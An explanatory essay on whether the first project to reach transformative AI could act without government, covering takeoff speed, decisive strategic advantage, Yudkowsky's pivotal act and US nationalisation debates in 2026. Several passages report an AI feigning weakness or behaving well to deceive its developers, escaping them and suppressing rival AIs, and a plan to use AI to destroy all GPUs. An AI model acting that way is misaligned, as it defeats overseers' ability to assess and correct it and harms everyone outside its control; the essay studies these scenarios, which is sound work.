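# Could the First Project to Build Transformative AI Act Without Government? Takeoff Speed and the Concentration of Control

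## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence may one day change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and people who study that possibility disagree about who would be in charge. Much of the disagreement is about the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. If takeoff is very short, the first project to reach that level (a company, a government programme or a consortium) might decide what happens next on its own, without any government's help or consent. A takeoff lasting years would give rival companies and states time to catch up, object and bargain.

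Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) states this view compactly. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was summarising a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects a sudden takeoff, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual one. He explained that the debate matters because a fast takeoff gives little warning and no chance of trial and error, so the theory of how to make AI safe has to be ready beforehand. The advantage is that whoever has the first AI "will have complete control over the process". If that actor is smart, "they can do everything right without going through the usual government-lobbying channels."

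In a slow takeoff, everyone sees the change coming, and there is time to test weaker systems and win governments' support. But the outcome depends on ordinary political and economic competition, with "no real locus of control". Alexander thought a few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps Google, would still have influence, though.

Alexander made the claim while explaining the stakes of the debate, and he did not defend it at length. The claim also depends on a fast takeoff, and he found several of Yudkowsky's arguments for one unconvincing. He advised that the slower a takeoff you expect, the more you should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

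### Fast and slow takeoff

A fast takeoff lasts days to months and gives outsiders little warning. A slow takeoff lasts years, and weaker AI visibly changes the world first. Older writing uses the words differently. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, "fast" means minutes to days, "moderate" means months or years, and "slow" means decades or centuries, according to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*. Most of what people now call a slow takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and would still feel very quick to people living through it.

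The forecasting project AI Impacts complains that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous. Christiano tries to fix this with a test based on economic statistics. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, a growth rate of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. If today's output is 100, in a slow takeoff it might rise to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, then reach 400 in the fifth. In a fast takeoff it would grow at today's rate to 112 over the same four years, then double to 224 in the fifth. A takeoff counts as slow only if the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise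 every takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year has also doubled over any four-year period containing that year.

The test matters for the question of control because a government that had lived through four years of 19 per cent growth would know that something was happening. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. When Alexander wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, at 69 per cent.

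World output is a crude measure, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test for a slow takeoff, because it starts as such a small part of the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 1 unit of output in 100 and quadruples every year while everything else stays constant. Total output in successive years is then 100, 103, 115, 163 and 355. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, yet total output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling.

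Yudkowsky also distrusted the statistic because regulators can keep useful but imperfect AI off the market, so that it barely affects output, and because an AI with plans of its own might pretend to be weaker than it is. In either case, outsiders would see little change until very late, even if the underlying progress had been smooth.

### Transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy set out the term "transformative AI" in 2016, in Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It means AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky listed three ways for AI to qualify:

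- It could perform, unaided, all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the term "transformative AI" describes. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

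Transformative AI is a lower bar than superintelligence, Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. An AI that took over half the world's paid work would be transformative, but it might not give its developer control over any army. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, allows that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if transformative AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did. A project could therefore be the first to build transformative AI and still control nothing beyond its own product.

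Alexander's fast case requires something stronger, and the usual route to it is an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could then design even better ones.

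Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, with robots, manufacture more chips. The software loop is the quickest, because training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years. Each loop's path depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, with each doubling coming sooner than the last, but if r is below 1, the initial burst dies down.

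The type of loop also affects who ends up with power. Forethought expects that an explosion in software alone would most likely begin in the United States and would strongly concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also requires more chip factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, have a better chance of playing a large part, and power spreads more widely. A fast takeoff is therefore most likely to produce a single winner when software progress alone can drive it.

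### From speed to control

Alexander moved from a fast takeoff to a good outcome in a few sentences. Four claims lie between them, and any one could fail while the others hold:

1. A fast takeoff gives the first project a large lead.
2. A large lead gives it control.
3. Control removes its need for government.
4. A capable team will use that control well.

The first project's lead can be measured in calendar time, as how long the second project needs to reach the first one's current level, or in capability, as how much better the first project's AI is on a given day. A fast takeoff increases the capability lead even if the calendar lead stays the same. A three-month lead gives little advantage while models improve slowly, but if takeoff lasts three months, it could be the full difference between human-level AI and superintelligence. This is central to Bostrom's case for a single winner, which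 assumes that the second project cannot steal or copy the first one's work in the meantime.

Bostrom calls a large enough capability lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. Whether a project meets this very demanding standard depends on what its opponents have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes AI advancing through a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level the leader gains a decisive advantage over everyone below, including a rival just one level down, but there may be no such level. Very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent with today's systems but fail against one whose AI is only slightly worse.

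A project that gained such an advantage and used it fully could create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine, and he thought a singleton could also come about by broad agreement, without a technological breakthrough. A singleton would therefore not necessarily mean that a company was in control, since the agency could also be a state or a body set up by many states. The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several powers remain and none can dictate to the rest.

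Even if control removes the need for government, the project doesn't have control until the end of takeoff. Until then it operates inside some country, its data centres need electricity, and the police can find its staff. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that other states can interfere with a project if it becomes clear early on that it will end in decisive military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* mentions sabotage and even missile strikes. A fast takeoff helps the project here only insofar as it keeps those states from noticing or from acting in time.

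Alexander was optimistic that the winners would use control well because they are "presumably" a little smart, or they would not have been first. Winning the race is evidence of skill at building AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the team can make the AI safe, and no evidence that the team wants what other people want. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that the team would even be in control. Advanced AI will likely have its own goals, so a plan to use it to win a decisive strategic advantage may be flawed from the start.

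Mistakes would also be harder to correct under a singleton than they are now. Bostrom observed that if a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Under a singleton, there would be no other states to overtake it or intervene, and nowhere outside its control for people to go.

### Two meanings of "without government"

Acting without government can mean that a project doesn't need a government's help, and can build and use its AI without asking for new laws, public money or permission. It can also mean that the project is able to defy a government, and could carry on even if officials knew exactly what it was doing and ordered it to stop.

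Alexander's remark about lobbying fits the modest sense. Companies often act without lobbying, and they can do so as long as no law blocks them. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky contrasted AI with self-driving cars, which governments have to approve before they go on the road, whereas an AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval. "Complete control" is a stronger claim, because a project that must shut down when a court orders it to doesn't have it, however little help the project needed to get that far.

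A project needs power to defy a government, and that power may belong to the country rather than the laboratory. In a discussion of decisive strategic advantage on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Grace replied that this was plausible, but that it would have been hard for any small group involved to do so. In the same discussion, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize other people's without serious repercussions. He accepted, however, that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

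In late 2026 the leading projects are private companies, and those furthest ahead (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) are all American. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, while Sayem Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. If takeoff began from this position, acting without government would most probably mean doing without, or defying, the United States government.

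## The view that the first project would control the outcome

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that a single project could control the future. Bostrom begins by comparing how long takeoff lasts with how far apart in time the projects are. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second begins it. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. For takeoffs of intermediate length, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

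### How a lead of months could become decisive

Bostrom judged how far apart rivals tend to be by looking at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a very fast takeoff and shorter than one lasting decades.

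Six government programmes for weapons and spaceflight are weak evidence about AI companies. Bostrom accepted that AI may be more like mathematics, which needs no new factories. Mathematical ideas usually spread through journals, but secrecy can preserve a lead in mathematics too. Cryptographers working for the British government knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics didn't discover them until 1976 and 1978.

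Bostrom expected a gap to remain between rivals even if they could watch each other closely, because switching to a better approach can take many months. A reader in Grace's online group on the book objected that a rival with the leader's code could simply run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might depend on the leader's computers. Those delays are short compared with the time needed to build a new system, so Bostrom's argument is much weaker if rivals can steal the finished AI and not just observe the work.

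Copying normally helps followers and holds leaders back. Bostrom suggested that it may stop helping once the gap is large enough, comparing the follower to a racing cyclist who has fallen too far behind for the riders ahead to shelter him from the wind. The leader's new methods may depend on systems that the follower doesn't have. Secrets may also be easier to keep. Human organisations leak because employees resign, take bribes or join competitors, but the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own.

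Two projects' takeoffs can also overlap and still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year and the leader has a six-month head start. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, until it reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and enough time to disable its competitors.

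He also gives a simple model of why growth might speed up. The rate at which an AI's capability, I, improves equals the effort that people and AI put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Suppose people contribute a constant effort, c, and the difficulty falls as 1/I. Before the AI can help, dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom sets c so that capability doubles every 18 months. From the crossover on, the AI adds effort I, so dI/dt = (c + I)I. Capability then doubles within 7.5 months of the crossover and reaches a thousand times its crossover level in just under 18 months.

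If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, it is close to the leader when the leader reaches the crossover, with the leader only 26 per cent more capable. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the rival is still below four times that level, so the same six-month lead makes the leader about 260 times more capable.

Bostrom meant the model only as an illustration, and it assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better. If improvements became harder to find, growth could slow and the rival might catch up. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* also argues that one project could win in a slower takeoff, but it concedes that the Industrial Revolution gave enormous power to several nations rather than one, and they kept one another in check.

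### Builders and controllers

If one project did gain a decisive advantage, the people who built the AI might not decide how to use it. The Manhattan Project, which developed the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Scientists and engineers created the bomb, but the US military controlled them. The military took direction from the government, which answered to the American electorate, then about a tenth of the world's adults. When Bostrom asked how large the winning project would be, he meant how many people's wishes would guide the AI.

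Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project they believed was close to takeoff, so a small laboratory could build the first transformative AI and still be under a state's control. Grace raised the possibility that the developer would instead sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each setting its own goals. The company's AI might then do much of the world's work without the company ruling anyone.

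Bostrom also asked whether a project with a decisive advantage would use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed placing nuclear technology under an international agency in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but Stalin refused.

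People and states have several reasons not to try to seize power. They rarely gamble everything they have for a chance of much more, they can't foresee how the attempt will turn out, and conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably destructive. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, 35 of the 60 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

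Superintelligence would weaken some of these restraints. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone. An AI acting for itself would have no fellow conspirators to fear. *The polarity problem* adds that a power-seeking AI would probably stop other AI systems from gaining similar power, which would be easiest while they were too weak to defend themselves. Human developers would still have to fear their fellow conspirators, so this part of the argument applies better to an AI that has escaped its developers than to the developers themselves.

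### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden winner

Yudkowsky expected a much faster takeoff than the one in Bostrom's example. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Alexander, Hanson thought the AI revolution would unfold over decades or centuries, like the Industrial Revolution, as inventors built on one another's inventions.

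Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from that debate, uses the example of a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly (y = mt), but if the investor buys more bonds with it, the investment compounds (dy/dt = my). An AI that rewrites its own design similarly reinvests its gains in the system that produces them. Yudkowsky thought this process would either die down quickly or "go FOOM", his phrase for explosive growth. He thought only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would keep it at a pace people could follow.

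A commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky argued that people can follow only a narrow range of the possible speeds, just as the temperatures they can live in are rare in the universe. But another commenter said AI progress doesn't start at a random speed, because people do the work at first, and even a very intelligent AI would need the human economy to make parts for it.

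A second argument better explains why one project might leave the others behind. Yudkowsky repeatedly compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction. *Why AI may not foom* explains the comparison. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of further splits each split causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff, Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky answered that there is a "very huge gap" between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while the second has grown about 22,000 times. The threshold works like r = 1 in Forethought's account of intelligence explosions. A small improvement could take one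 project past it while its nearest rival was still just below.

Hanson doubted that a single improvement could matter that much. In a passage that Grace quotes, he recalled that in nine years of AI research he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference. He thought getting many details right mattered more.

Yudkowsky's counterexamples in 2021 included DeepMind's programs for playing Go (AlphaGo) and predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold 2). He thought AlphaGo contained little new technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also argued that having most of the ingredients of a technology doesn't bring most of its effects. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of people's "brain tech" but have had far less than 10 per cent of people's impact.

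Christiano replied that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes up a problem that had attracted little money, so they should be rare in an industry that has invested trillions of dollars. He also thought that if a prototype could take off in a day, an earlier one would already have taken off in a month.

Yudkowsky thought that approval requirements, which hold back self-driving cars, would slow many other useful products while dangerous research continued. Designing a vaccine already takes only a day, he wrote, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would change little. He saw similar barriers in housing, aircraft and medical technology. A research prototype could therefore be far ahead of anything on sale. Christiano thought it implausible that such barriers would hold AI back across the whole world. He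 argued that AI has plenty of room to raise output in factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors, and that some countries would surely allow it.

If Yudkowsky is right, officials who only see AI when a company applies to sell it would learn very little about the research that mattered. But he didn't expect the winning company to be in control. His main forecast was that economic growth would continue at about 5 per cent a year until the AI killed everyone. His argument is about the power of the first AI, and it applies to the first project only if the project can control that AI.

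He may also have overestimated the speed. Pimpale explains in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Yudkowsky and others were at first sceptical of deep learning and thought explicitly programmed AI was more feasible. Such an AI could improve itself without long training runs. Pimpale expects a takeoff based on today's language models to last months to years, with several projects possibly going through it at once. That would make a decisive advantage less likely, though Bostrom's one-year example shows that one would still be possible.

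### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky thought that if a project did manage to make its AI safe, it would have to use the AI to stop all its rivals. He called this a "pivotal act" and explained why he thought it was necessary in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of tasks.

He argued that refusing to build AGI only buys time, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. In his view, building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help, because someone less careful will build a dangerous one a few months later. He concluded that while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must do something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that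 kills everyone.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI, using microscopic machines that the AI would design. He said he didn't advocate this. He considered all known pivotal acts too politically unacceptable to discuss, so he chose an example that slightly overstated the power needed. He also thought that no weak pivotal act existed, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop the other projects.

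A company that destroyed every advanced chip as a pivotal act would attack property in dozens of countries and defy all their governments at once.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected that planning for such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) considers plans to shut down other AI projects by hacking, physical sabotage, mass media campaigns or threats. A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and as it grew, its own staff would begin to suspect colleagues who seemed less committed. Once it had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to act rashly before anyone could stop it.

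Competitors would react too. They would hear of the plan because staff change jobs, and they would have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety. Critch expected them to race harder and take more risks, which would increase the danger that the plan was supposed to end.

Critch agreed that careless projects could cause human extinction, and he supported developing ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies doing this themselves. He thought a company would probably develop surprising capabilities before it reached AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. Coordinating them would require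 more effort, but no one would have to take such extreme risks.

One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts were not making the logical mistake Critch described but were more pessimistic about persuading global institutions. The commenter added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if no one can make humanity do it. Yudkowsky had given a reason for that pessimism in his debate with Christiano. He said that governments were clearly alarmed by Covid, yet regulators still worked slowly and rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own supply.

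Critch's alternative also depends on takeoff speed. It needs a period in which AI is impressive enough to alarm outsiders but not yet powerful enough to escape their control, and a fast takeoff might provide only weeks. His warning about distrust and racing applies at any speed, because a company would have its plan for years before takeoff. Yudkowsky himself later called for everyone to stop, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

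### The project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) reaches Bostrom's conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power. A project that can make its AI follow instructions has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow. It can write a constitution for the AI, but someone must settle unclear cases and approve changes, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. By default, the project would control its AI and any later systems that the AI builds.

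After a large enough intelligence explosion, this ordinary company arrangement would govern an AI more powerful than anything else in the world. The AI might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought admits that these examples are speculative, but unless other actors stepped in quickly, the project would become a de facto world government. The project itself would decide whether to give that power away, for instance by publishing the AI or handing it to political leaders.

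For the first project to control the outcome, the intelligence explosion has to be fast and last long enough to produce very great capabilities, and the project has to manage it without depending much on outsiders. Forethought claims only that the evidence can't rule out these conditions. Even the project's board might not be in charge, because a chief executive might outwit it, collude with it, or start ignoring it once the company had AGI.

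Forethought also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once its growing power becomes clear. A government project wouldn't face that obstacle, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips unless they got access to the AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure because it could include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democracies run the first project.

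The first project might well control the outcome, but on Forethought's reasoning it is more likely to do so if it already belongs to a state. This weakens the idea that a company could do without government.

### Getting safety right the first time

Alexander hoped that a smart team with complete control would "do everything right". But a takeoff fast enough to give the team control would also deprive it of the usual ways of finding out what is right. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably work out how to make AI safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In his view, the problem is so dangerous because no one would be left to learn from a failed "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone.

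Experiments on weaker AI would help, but Yudkowsky expected some problems to appear only in stronger systems. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can behave well in order to deceive its developers. In addition, a correction that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one.

A long lead doesn't fully solve this. A project a year ahead could spend that year on tests, but an AI weak enough to test safely wouldn't give it complete control. To get that, it would have to run a much more powerful system, and a mistake at that point could be fatal. Even people who think Yudkowsky exaggerates the danger can accept that a team with a few weeks will find fewer faults than a team with several years.

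Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, compared fast and slow takeoffs and preferred a slow one. Safety researchers today have to guess what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff they would have time to study systems close to advanced AI, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps as widely as concern about climate change, and the amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times.

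They expected a slow takeoff to produce several powerful actors, because developers would license their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. They weren't sure this was better overall, but it would probably keep the balance of power closer to today's for a while, and a single AI that turned against its developers would be less likely to ruin everything.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord based these multiples on rough judgement, not calculation. Yudkowsky's Covid example is a reason to doubt the largest, since public alarm doesn't always produce useful work. If he is also right that the worst problems appear only in very capable systems, extra years with weaker systems would be worth less than Cotton-Barratt and Ord supposed.

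Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised anyone who can influence events to push for a slow takeoff. But they thought technical safety researchers should concentrate on a fast one, because so few other people would have time to help. These aims sometimes conflict. An AI modelled closely on the brain might be harder to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But being hard to understand might also make it worse at improving itself, and so make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought this might be a reason to prefer this kind of AI.

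## The view that the government would take control first

A government can gain control of transformative AI by letting a company do most of the work and then taking over. Many people who expect one project to pull far ahead also expect such a takeover, because an AI powerful enough to make its developer supreme would alarm the developer's government.

### Watching and seizing the leader

Bostrom thought a powerful state might nationalise projects at home and also try to acquire projects in other countries through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. A state that couldn't acquire a foreign project might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

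States can take control first only if they see an intelligence explosion coming. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies didn't appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. He expected the agencies to start monitoring researchers once prestigious scientists commonly believed it might be imminent. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress.

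A state that wants to keep track of the leading project may only have to watch the few projects with the most resources, but a state that wants to stop all unauthorised work would have to watch many small groups and individuals, since any of them might make some progress. Seizing the leader is therefore much easier than enforcing a ban on everyone. But if the second project is only weeks behind, the state will soon have to seize or stop that one too.

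Bostrom thought AI would be harder to monitor than technologies that need a lot of equipment, because AI research "requires only a personal computer". But developers now train leading models in very large data centres, which are hard to hide, so his argument about monitoring the leading project is stronger than when he made it. Officials could still know about a data centre without knowing what the AI in it can do.

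In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (2023), the academic Mark Carrigan found Bostrom's expectations politically naive and objected to the assumption that technology firms aren't already part of the national security infrastructure. If he is right, the state may not need to discover the leading project, because the two already work together. The state may also be slower to treat a trusted supplier as a threat.

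### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent prediction of a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought it insane to expect the government to let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

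He expected frightening events to change minds in Washington. An AI might help novices make biological weapons, an AI might hack critical systems by itself, or officials might discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories. The companies would then merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

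Aschenbrenner agreed with much of the case for a single winner. He thought it quite plausible that the chief executive of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. But he expected officials to see that too, and to insist on a military chain of command. He also thought no company could protect its AI from a determined Chinese effort to steal it.

Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow. He imagined a year in which the situation changes every week. Safety tests on the next system look ambiguous, and the project has to decide whether to delay training by three months. Intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead. He wasn't confident that a government project would handle this competently, but he trusted start-ups even less.

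His main evidence that governments can move suddenly was the American response to Covid. In late February 2020, few American officials took the disease seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of GDP.

The atomic bomb, his other precedent, shows how slow the early stages can be. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, and the government formed a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December.

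More than two years passed between the warning and the full-scale effort. A government that took that long to respond to AI would act only after a fast takeoff was over. Aschenbrenner's forecast holds only if weaker AI alarms officials well before takeoff, so it fits a slow takeoff better than a fast one.

The idea has some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The study, which drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that such a project wouldn't be easy to set up or secure. But when *Time* asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he would nationalise the leading laboratories, he said no (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Aschenbrenner's deadline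 has not passed, but the administration would have to change course to meet it.

### Why a company would find it hard to refuse

Forethought ranks a private company below both a single state and a group of states as a potential world government, because the company's own government can watch and overpower it. A credible threat to take over the company might be enough. Forethought therefore expects the government to end up leading a private project anyway, but under an arrangement that officials make hastily and without other countries.

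These reasons are strongest early in takeoff. An army gives the state an advantage over a company whose AI is only a good chatbot, but perhaps not over one whose AI can disable armies. The government has to act after the company's power becomes clear but before it is too great to overcome.

The government might start by informally monitoring the leading laboratories rather than seizing them. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 post, describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each laboratory and ask to follow its progress. They say the request is unofficial and that nobody wants the fuss of involving Congress or the president. The companies know that refusing could bring legal trouble, so they agree. The officials are then well placed to take partial or complete control if AGI starts to look imminent.

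The post argues that existing law already gives the government many ways to threaten companies, including export controls on technology with military uses. Its author isn't a lawyer and relied partly on chatbots for the legal analysis, so these claims need caution. The practical argument is more convincing. The government where a company's staff and leaders live has power over them. The author thought takeoff would have to be "quite fast" for a company to escape a government fully determined to control it.

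### From contracts to ownership

The government could control AI projects in many ways without owning them. *Soft Nationalization* calls the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", because the AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike any industry a state has nationalised before. It predicts that the US government will increase its control step by step as AI raises more security concerns. Aschenbrenner also thought literal nationalisation unnecessary. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers.

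One way to compare these forms is by whether they would let the government stop a company from training an AI that officials thought too dangerous.

An ordinary contract would not give the government control. It lets the government decide what it buys and on what terms, but the company can still build other things for other customers. The government gains more influence if it pays for most of the work, as it does with bombers.

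Security rules would go further. Aschenbrenner expected that researchers would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in secure rooms, and have limited freedom to leave. These rules would let the government decide who can work on the AI and where, and officials enforcing them would probably learn what the company was building. The company could still choose what to train, unless the rules also required approval for each new system.

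A small shareholding brings in money but little authority. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government 5 per cent of its shares. A stake of that size wouldn't normally let the government overrule a board. Trump, having rejected nationalisation, told *Time* that he might take stakes in the companies, and pointed to the government's 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion. Stan adds that both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

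If the government held half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, but it couldn't force through a decision that all the other owners opposed. It could also only block decisions it knew about. Shareholders don't usually vote on whether to train a model, so seats on the board would matter more than the shares.

Only nationalisation, or a joint venture under government command, would let officials both stop the training and order the company to do something else. They could then decide what the AI is for, who can use it, and whether the public hears about it.

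### The American argument over nationalisation in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, brought public ownership of AI companies into mainstream American politics in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, written for the New York Times, he argued that because companies had built AI from humanity's books, art, conversations and computer code, the public should share the wealth and have a direct role in deciding how the technology develops. He wanted the government to have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board.

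The bill Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts and give them 90 days to separate their AI business from their other operations. The shares would go into a public fund. His press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that an annual dividend of 5 per cent could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

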